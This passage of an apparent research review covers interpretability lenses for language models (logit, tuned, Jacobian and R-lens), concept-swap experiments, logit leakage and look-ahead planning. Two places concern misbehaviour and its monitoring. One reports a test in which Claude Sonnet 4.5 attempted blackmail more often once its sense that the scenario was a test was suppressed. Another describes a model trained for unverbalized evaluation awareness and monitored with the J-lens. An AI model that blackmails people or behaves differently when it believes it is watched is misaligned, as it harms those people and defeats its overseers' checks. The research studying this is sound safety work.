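The intermediate word was readable about equally often in both families, in 13 of 22 cases for GPT-2 and 47 of 73 for Qwen3. But the hidden states of the Qwen3 models varied about twice as much along the lens's main directions as chance would predict, while those of GPT-2 varied no more than chance. Swapping the intermediate word also changed answers only in Qwen3. GPT-2 may therefore lack the structure that the J-lens is meant to find. If so, the lens's failure on GPT-2 is weak evidence about newer models, but a readable word is also poor evidence that a model has this structure. The researcher attributes the difference to modern pretraining, though the two families differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer.

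Other tests on newer models favor the J-lens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports that his group replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the Jacobian on only 25 texts and left out the first four tokens of each, where the states were abnormally large. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* found that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six of Anthropic's sets of test prompts, even in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, although both lenses did very badly on two sets.

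The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be slight. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for correct answers that the Italian model Minerva-7B encoded but did not output. The study counted only answers ranked in the top ten, and the J-lens detected 25 while the logit lens detected 21. The J-lens ranked the four additional answers eighth or ninth, and the logit lens ranked them between 17th and 21st. With a cutoff of 25, both lenses would have detected these four.

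Which lens works better also depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times, and prompted three of them to think of a sport without naming it. In the middle layers of one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, though weakly.

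### Early layers that only look empty

The J-lens shows little but noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, perhaps only because the lens doesn't work there. In other models, at least part of the noise comes from the lens.

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected that errors build up as the Jacobian passes back through many layers. They changed how it treats two kinds of nonlinear step. When computing the effect of a change, they hold the divisor in each normalization constant, and they treat each neuron's gate as a fixed multiplier. The model itself runs as before. The resulting R-lens shows far fewer of what they call "trash tokens" in the early layers, and it often finds the expected concept much sooner:

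| Text | Position | Concept | First layer with the R-lens | First layer with the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the country where sushi originated is | sushi | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of | Jordan | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| A sentence with the typo "aganst" | aganst | against | 4 | never |

The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Even the number of bands depends on the lens. When Blank and colleagues compared the geometry of the layers in Qwen 3.6 27B, they found four or five bands using J-lens directions and two or three using R-lens directions.

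The R-lens may also be biased. Treating a gate as a fixed multiplier comes closer to measuring the effect of a concept at full strength than the effect of a tiny change. In the "Mars" example, raising x from 0 to 2 adds 1 to "red", a slope of 0.5, as in the regression. So the R-lens could bring back some of the skipping ahead that the J-lens avoids. Blank and colleagues found that removing R-lens directions for intermediate words usually reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions. This evidence supports the R-lens but has the same weakness as the 2023 defense of the tuned lens, because removing a word can affect the model's output even if the lens shows that word too early.

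Researchers now often compare lenses on Anthropic's six sets of prompts. *How to track your tangent space* (2026), for instance, uses them to compare versions of the Jacobian. For each prompt, it records the best rank that any target word reaches in any layer of a chosen range, so a lens scores the same whether it finds "Japan" in the lowest layer of that range or the highest. Blank and colleagues instead average the success rate over layers, so a lens scores higher if it shows the word at more depths. A lens that shows answers too early could do well on either score, because neither penalizes this.

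### Concepts without a token

All these lenses can list only tokens. Nanda expects a model that has computed the number 22 to have a direction for it even if its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but a token readout has no entry for that direction. "Black hole" appears at best as "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" isn't a good solution, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

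*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts* introduces Concept Lens to deal with this. The method takes highly ranked tokens from a J-lens readout as possible first words and has the model complete each one with the prompt in view. It then places each phrase in a fixed, neutral text and records the hidden states that follow. A phrase scores high if the direction of these states matches that of the state under study. For a question about the boundary around an object with enough gravity to trap light, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

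Across 2,400 such prompts and five models, Concept Lens put the expected phrase in the top ten 36.6 percent of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5 percent when it started from the R-lens. A method with a fixed list of concepts did so 21.7 percent of the time. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When the researchers added the phrase, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 percent of cases.

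The model proposes the phrases after reading the prompt, so they may reflect the text rather than the hidden state. To test this, the researchers kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the hidden state from a different prompt, and the ranking changed to match the new state. They acknowledge a deeper problem, which also applies to Anthropic's prompts. The model may not form the expected concept on its way to the answer, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean the lens failed.

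A different vocabulary can reveal different concepts. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that each contain a whole phrase. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in J-lens readouts when the text was ambiguous. They first noticed these tokens at a line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", where the reader can't yet tell prose from verse. "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The Chinese phrase tokens were much less common when extra text made the meaning clear. They also appeared in readouts for crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, and less often for Wikipedia articles. The work is preliminary, and the tokens may appear while the model resolves an ambiguity without helping to resolve it. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing but have no token for it.

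Researchers who monitor a concept that has no single token must choose a list of related words, and this choice can determine the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to predict whether a specially trained model would produce a certain marker in its reply. With Anthropic's word list, the median score over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance. An extended list raised the score to 0.717 with the same lens and hidden states. Someone who tried only the first list would probably have concluded that the hidden states lacked the information.

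Most of each hidden state lies outside the J-space, so no such list of tokens can capture it. Even when Gurnee and colleagues isolated Claude's vector for a single concept, only 6 to 7 percent of its variance lay in the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the J-lens showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead" at the decisive position, yet the part of the state that controlled the model's decision lay entirely outside the J-space.

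### What the final scores reveal about an image

Hidden states also contain information that has no bearing on the choice of token, and some of it reaches the final logits. *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, measured how much. The researchers showed three models images of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". A good reply needs only one bit of information. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the image from the hidden states, from tuned lens readouts or from the final logits alone, and tested the probes on new images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results included these:

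| Information given to the probe | Color of the object in question | Size of the object in question | Error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens scores of "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Final logits of the top 30 to 40 tokens | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
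| Final logits of twice as many tokens | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |

The first two result columns show accuracy, and the last shows average error, where lower is better. The final logits of "yes" and "no" contain little beyond the answer, but a few dozen more logits reveal the object's color almost as well as the whole hidden state.

Some leakage is unavoidable because each logit is a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers, so a large enough set of logits completely determines the normalized hidden state. Surprisingly few are needed. The question often mentions the color, which might by itself explain the color column, since the model has to keep track of what it is looking for. But the probes could also recover properties that the question didn't mention. With ordinary photographs, for example, they could often predict whether a person was in the picture.

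This is a privacy risk because some companies let users see the 20 highest logits. Using only those logits, the probes for Qwen3-VL-8B still identified the color correctly up to 48 percent of the time, and a probe trained on as few as 100 queries did better than chance.

The results also make candidate lists harder to interpret. A token far down the list may score higher for one image than for another because of an object in the background, even though it would make no sense as a reply to either. The tuned lens is also affected. It is meant to track the model's provisional answer from layer to layer, but the scores it gives "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers also depend on how many other objects are in the image.

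## Does the model use what the readouts show?

A readout can accurately show information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. In the Apple study, the scores of a few dozen tokens revealed objects in a picture that were irrelevant to the reply. "Mars" or "basketball" might likewise appear in a middle layer without affecting the output. To test this, researchers replace the word's representation in the hidden state with another word's and check whether the output changes to match.

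If the middle layers hold concepts the model uses, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer to any question that depends on the animal. If "spider" is only an early guess at the next word, or a by-product of the lens, the answer should stay the same.

### How a coordinate swap works

Most of the evidence comes from the coordinate swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The swap uses the directions that the J-lens assigns to tokens. Suppose, in an invented model, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (4.6, 0.8, 2). The researcher first writes the state as an amount of each direction plus a remainder at right angles to both:

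(4.6, 0.8, 2) = 4 × spider + 1 × ant + (0, 0, 2)

The next step exchanges the two amounts and leaves the remainder alone:

1 × spider + 4 × ant + (0, 0, 2) = (3.4, 3.2, 2)

The researcher puts this vector back into the model, lets the remaining layers run and looks at the output. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix V, the general formula is

c = V⁺ h

new h = h + V (c with its entries exchanged − c)

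where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts. A dot product would not do here, because the directions overlap. The dot product of the state with "ant" is 3.4, but 2.4 of that comes from "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues usually make the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, which makes it harder for the model to recover "spider" from a position or layer they left unchanged. In some experiments they also double the size of the change, which in the example would give −2 of "spider" and 7 of "ant".

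### Changing an intermediate step

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this on 50 factual prompts that also need two steps, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original word. A swap counted as a success only if the answer implied by the new word became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded less often on all three models.

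Similar interventions work on models that take images as input. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Replacing the parts of the hidden state related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Replacing the parts related to the capital as well made the intervention succeed more often across the experiment's questions.

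### Does the swap smuggle in the answer?

The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6". Swapping the animals would then add part of the new answer directly, so the model would not have to compute the number of legs from the animal. Alternatively, the model might combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get "Paris". Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer even if the model never identified the country first.

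Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If swapping the intermediate word worked only because the swap contained some of the answer, both kinds should start to work at the same depth. At the median, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier. The explanation is therefore a poor one in general, though it may still hold in some cases. In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

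Arithmetic gives a cleaner test, because the same number can replace the result of either of two steps. Sonnet 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the calculation used earlier with Opus 4.5. Replacing the direction for 21 with the one for 63 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing the direction for 42 with the one for 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. The same direction led to different answers, which suggests that it did not itself contain an answer.

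The model also seems to combine "multiply" and "2" into one operation. The J-lens showed "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model choose between two letters. They gave it a history of choices ending in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the directions for these words changed the model's answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. "Switch" has no obvious connection to the letter B outside this prompt, so its direction is unlikely to contain the answer.

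### Does the swap only make a word likelier?

A J-lens direction by construction tends to make its token more likely, so it is not surprising when a swap gets the model to say the new word. In one such test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

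They then tested whether other vectors for the same concept would also work. For each concept, they took the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average of such states for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made from 16 token directions, and a remainder. With every change scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space parts moved the target into the model's top five next tokens in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5 percent, and swapping the J-lens directions did so in 88 percent.

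This comparison favors the J-space part, which is normally much smaller than the remainder, because giving both parts the same length increases the J-space part's relative weight nearly fourfold. The result shows which part has more effect per unit of length, but not which has more effect in an ordinary run.

In a second, more informative control, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainders while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values at every position and layer. The remainders then had no effect, so their earlier small effect must have passed through the J-space. Results from another model, Llama 70B, are more mixed. Viswanath found that adding a concept's remainder raised the log probability of its token by 21 nats, although the model never named the concept when asked.

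In the two-step questions, the model can't succeed by repeating the swapped-in word, because the correct answer after the swap is a different word. On 90 of these questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept gave the new answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder gave it in 28 percent, and that rate fell to 6 percent when the J-lens amounts were held fixed.

There is also direct evidence that J-lens directions in the middle layers do more than make the model say their words next. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, by taking a word's direction, scaling it to the length of the last token's hidden state, and adding it to that state. Logit lens directions made the word the top prediction for at least 90 percent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. J-lens directions did so only from layers 22 to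 30.

Removing a direction can even make its word more likely. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower for France, and asked it to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. When they removed the direction for the implied country in the early part of the middle band, the model gave that country about five times as often. It could still name the implied country correctly when asked for it. Removing the direction in later layers made the model less likely to give the implied country under either instruction. The model apparently uses the direction to avoid the word in the earlier layers and to produce it in the later ones.

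The problem is harder to rule out when the model writes at length. In the test where emails gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. The share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may no longer have represented the situation as artificial, or the intervention may only have kept those words out of its written reasoning, which later steps depend on.

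### Why swaps fail

If several parts of the model read "France" from the same direction, replacing that direction should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match China.

They then ran 192 swaps on countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. The new answer ranked first in 76 swaps, or 101 when they doubled the change. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, month swaps sometimes worked, animal swaps rarely did, and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer.

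Swaps tended to fail when the hidden state had pointed only weakly along the original word's direction. For number words, this could be because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents "seven" along a different direction from the one the J-lens assigns. A failed swap is consistent with both explanations.

Zahedi and colleagues dealt with this by adding an upper limit. They used prompts with five worked examples and a final question, such as "France", whose answer is "Paris". They applied the J-lens swap only to the state at "France". For the upper limit, they replaced that whole state with the one from the same prompt with "Japan" in place of "France". They also tried changes of the same size as the J-lens swap in random directions.

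| Task | J-lens swap | Random change | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The swap results are from the best layer for each task. In the last two tasks, the copied state clearly contains the information required for the task, but the J-lens directions don't capture it. Words with many dictionary senses also tended to rank lower in the J-lens readout at their own position. Zahedi and colleagues think this is because the Jacobian is an average over contexts, which blurs a word like "flat" more than a name like "Japan".

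The J-lens is therefore an imperfect tool for changing states, even where it works. On the two factual tasks, the swap changed the state by only 1 to 5 percent of its length and had 79 and 62 percent of the effect of copying at the same layer. A larger change also amplifies any noise in the direction. According to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool for trying these swaps, swaps can easily be too strong for smaller models, which need them in fewer layers.

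Some failures occur because the concept has no token of its own. The first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" are fragments, and swapping the fragments' directions did not change Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer. Gurnee and colleagues then built directions for whole words from passages that break off just before the word. Swapping these whole-word directions changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* also reports that swapping whole-phrase directions shifted open models' answers towards those the new phrases implied.

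### Readable words that the model does not use

A successful swap at every position shows that the model uses the word somewhere, but not that it uses the word everywhere it is readable. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

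Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city's position could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time. But Zahedi and colleagues found that the model did not use the state or country at the answer position. Someone who looked only at the readout there would see "Texas" followed by "Austin" in the next layers and probably conclude the model was working out the capital at that position.

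A likely reason is that the useful information has already moved. In the country-to-capital task, the country could still be read from its own position after about layer 21, but changing the hidden state there no longer affected the answer, because later positions had already picked up the information.

Whether the model uses a word can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and paired each passage with four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" across the tokens of the question.

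| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was readable about equally often in all four tasks. In the last task, the passage contained a French sentence, which the model still detected after the swap. It also gave the French answer when asked for the word for "hello" or for the currency before the euro.

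Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the readable word for reporting and flexible reasoning, but does more automatic tasks without it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare this to a similar split between flexible and routine processing in the human brain. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that information is conscious when many brain processes can share it.

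The experiment shows only that the readable "Spanish" at the question tokens had no effect on the continuation. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage when it continued the text. The readable "Spanish" within the passage might have affected the continuation.

In the line-length experiment, by contrast, the model uses information that isn't readable. When Sonnet 4.5 continues text with a fixed line width, it has to track the number of characters in each line. In 11 such passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped every count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties. The model still broke the line in the same place. But the swap changed its answer from "46" to "65" when they asked how long a line was, and from "F" to "S" when they asked for the first letter of the count.

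But while the model was continuing the text, the J-lens showed no numbers. If the state contains almost nothing along either direction, exchanging the two amounts barely changes it, so the swap was unlikely to move the line break. The model places line breaks well even when the J-lens shows no count, and the count appears when a question requires it.

### Removing the strongest directions

Swaps test one word at a time. To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens that were among the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning without preventing it from outputting the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

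The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the model's next-token predictions changed much less. Where they did change, the model usually produced fluent but more generic text, such as a continuation that ignored the topic of a medical paper.

The results on 14 tasks followed a similar pattern. Even the heavy version had little effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgments or finding an answer within a passage. On translation, analogies, summaries, trivia and sonnets, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school math problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

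The experiment spared the ten likeliest next tokens, which left in place many of the directions that matter most for ordinary prediction. A running guess at the next token could therefore remain almost intact, so the result doesn't rule out such a guess or show that ordinary prediction is independent of token directions.

The 14 tasks also don't separate reasoning cleanly from routine processing. Most of the tasks that were little affected let the model choose from options or copy from the text, while most of those where performance fell required it to come up with words of its own. Removing a word's direction at one position might prevent the model from using that word several tokens later, which would make a translation worse even if no reasoning were involved. The math result is harder to explain this way, since the final answer is the same whether or not the model writes out its steps.

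### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would separate the readable word from everything else in the state. It would start with pairs of matching texts in which a single change alters the word that the J-lens shows, as when "Dallas" becomes "San Francisco" and "Texas" becomes "California". At one position and layer, the researcher would make three edits to the first text, each time letting the run continue:

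- copy the whole hidden state from the second text, to find the largest effect that any change there could have
- copy only the amounts of "Texas" and "California"
- copy everything except those two amounts, and hold them at their original values in all later layers and positions

If the model relies on the readable word, the second edit should have nearly as much effect as the first, and the third should have almost none. If the word is a by-product, the third edit should have nearly as much effect as the first, and the second should have almost none. Copying natural amounts would avoid the rescaling used in the sport test. The first edit would show whether a failure came from a poor direction or from the model no longer using the information at that position.

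Gurnee and colleagues have held J-lens amounts fixed on Claude, and Zahedi and colleagues have copied whole states on Gemma. But both mostly used prompts in which the answer depends on a known word. To find out how often models use what the readouts show, researchers would also need to test words taken from readouts of randomly chosen ordinary text, and measure the effect on many later tokens as well as the next one.

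## How far ahead do hidden states carry future words?

A hidden state can represent a word that the model writes only several tokens later. Researchers often call this planning, but they have used the term for three findings that need different evidence:

- someone can decode the later word from the state
- the state causes the later word, so changing the state changes the word
- the state also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word

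In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the term latent planning only when a representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word later (forward planning) and affects the words before it (backward planning). In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Decoding a future word from a hidden state is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning.

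### Decoding "York" before "New"

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much one hidden state reveals about later tokens. It used GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model from 2021. In the paper's example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". The question is whether the state at "in", which has to produce "New", also contains "York".

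Two kinds of method test whether a hidden state carries words beyond the next one. The linear methods extend the tuned lens. For text that reads "in New York", one method trains a map from the hidden state at "in" to the final hidden state at "New", which the unembedding matrix would turn into "York". Another predicts the token scores at that position directly. The intervention methods copy the state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and check whether the model continues with "New York". The most successful version replaces the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to extract as much as possible from the copied state.

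| Method | Second token ahead | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to token scores | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Copying into a fixed prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Copying into a trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

These are the accuracies at the best layer for each method. The copying methods do about as well at four tokens as at two, or even better, probably because they supply the tokens in between. To predict "York", for example, the model has both the copied state and the word "New". The fair comparison for the 48.4 percent is therefore a predictor that also uses the previous token. A bigram table, which lists the token that most often follows each token, scored 20.1 percent, so the state adds a good deal of information about the second token. Pal and colleagues have no such baseline for the third and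 fourth tokens, where a fair one would use two or three preceding tokens.

The test also included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and text at those positions is probably easier to predict than average. Accuracy on the second token was 26 percent when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent, and 95 percent when its confidence was above 90 percent.

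The trained prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. This fits the view that middle layers hold more than a guess at the next token. But when a researcher copies a state into layer 14, another 14 layers still process it. Those layers might retrieve "York" from a state that contained only "Madison Square Garden", much as the tuned lens can produce "red" from "Mars".

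### Prepared for later, or useful now?

Training scores each position only on its own next token, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should contain information about later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes information at one position for use at later positions. For example, it might compute "basketball" at "Jordan" because that information will help predict a later word. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. For example, to predict "New" after "located in", the model has to represent something like "New York City", which also helps it predict "York".

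Pre-caching is possible because later positions attend to earlier states. An error at a later position can therefore change how the model computes the earlier state:

training signal at position i = gradient of the loss at i + sum over later positions j of the gradient of the loss at j

Wu and colleagues trained a model so that each position learned only from its own prediction, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but training doesn't reward it for storing information there for later predictions, which is called pre-caching. If the myopic model predicts text much worse than a normally trained one, pre-caching must matter.

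They first confirmed that transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. In an artificial task, each position received a random number x. The correct output was usually x itself, but sometimes it was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer model does best if it computes sin(10x) at every position in advance, although this doesn't help with that position's own output. When the correct output was the sum 30 percent of the time, the normally trained model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of about 1.26.

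On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier states therefore came from information that was also useful at the position where the model computed it. The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, and Wu and colleagues consider it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. However, the Pythia models started from normally trained checkpoints, so the myopic versions began with any pre-caching those checkpoints had learned.

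Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. Their myopic training is stricter. Wu and colleagues let errors at later positions adjust the matrices that turn earlier states into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues block this as well. Blocking it makes useful attention harder to learn, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

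Rofin and colleagues point out a third source of apparently useless information, which they call circuit sharing. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it needs at one position can also appear at others where it serves no purpose. A later word decoded from a hidden state might therefore have no use at that position or any later one.

Rofin and colleagues tested whether the features most useful for decoding later tokens in Gemma 2 2B are the ones the model pre-caches. They removed each feature at one position and compared the change in predictions at later positions with the change in the next-token prediction. Separately, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further on. The features those maps relied on tended to affect later positions less, relative to their effect on the next-token prediction. Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong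 evidence for breadcrumbs.

It is good evidence about look-ahead in general, but weaker evidence against planning in particular cases. Features with unusually large effects on later positions often concerned code or other formal text. A feature that tracks an open bracket may affect the next fifty tokens without identifying any of them, so it adds little to a map trained to identify tokens.

### Paragraphs and chains of reasoning

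One state can also reveal the topic of a whole paragraph. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second one. In one method, they copied the states from all layers into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to a text embedding, a vector that a separate model can turn back into sentences. They measured how similar the results were to the real paragraph.

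| How the text was produced | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From a blank prompt | 0.20 |
| From the copied states | 0.43 |
| From the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| From the linear map | 0.55 |
| From the full context, written again | 0.82 |

The states at the break were therefore about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. They mostly conveyed the subject of the upcoming text. The linear map produced text in at least the right general domain 76 percent of the time, but that text matched the original in moderate detail only 3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the copied states. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole reply from the state at the end of the prompt recovered little beyond the reply's subject.

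Information about the second paragraph's topic also appeared late. In Gemma 2 9B, text generated from copied hidden states had a similarity to that topic of 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. Pochinkov and colleagues count decodable information as a sign of planning, but this pattern fits a simpler explanation, that the model starts representing each topic when it reaches the relevant paragraph. In one of their experiments, the prompt named both topics, so the model only had to look up the second.

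Reasoning models might need to look further ahead because they write long chains of thought before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict upcoming tokens from the hidden states along these chains, using 12 kinds of task. They counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the top five. Even by this lenient measure, accuracy passed 50 percent only for the next two tokens, and only in a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks. It was much lower in the standard Qwen3 model. The exceptions were regular tasks such as counting digits, where the chain repeats a pattern that makes later tokens easy to predict.

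Xu and colleagues also tried to read the final answer from the hidden states before the model reached it. One task asked whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. In the task-trained model, the readout's accuracy stayed at chance until the chain of thought had counted the last digit, then rose to 97 percent. This is an extreme case, since a partial count gives no information about whether the full count is even. For multiple-choice questions on common knowledge, the hidden states gave some indication of the answer from the start. But this early readout was less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought, so they interpret it as a rough impression rather than a plan.

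Ordinary text gives a similar range. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on varied documents and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

### Rhymes in Claude

Rhyming couplets are a better test of planning, because the second line has to rhyme with the first. A writer can improvise the second line and find a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

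In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team used attribution graphs, which trace influences between features in a simplified copy of the model, and found that candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break. They then altered these representations. According to Hanna and Ameisen, this changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it, which satisfies both of their conditions for planning.

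Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have had to look for the same behavior elsewhere.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning just one word ahead. They wrote sentences in which a small word has to agree with the word after it, and gave them to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Choice | Beginning of the sentence | Next token | Later word |
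|---|---|---|---|
| a or an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| is or are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| el or la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

Every model usually wrote "a" where it was correct. For "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80 percent of the time, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". On the arithmetic sentences, models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly. Smaller ones often produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

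Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that rewrite the activity of each feed-forward block as a small number of features. At "is", before the model had written "an", they found features that represented "accountant". Turning these features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not have this effect. These changes had little effect on "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

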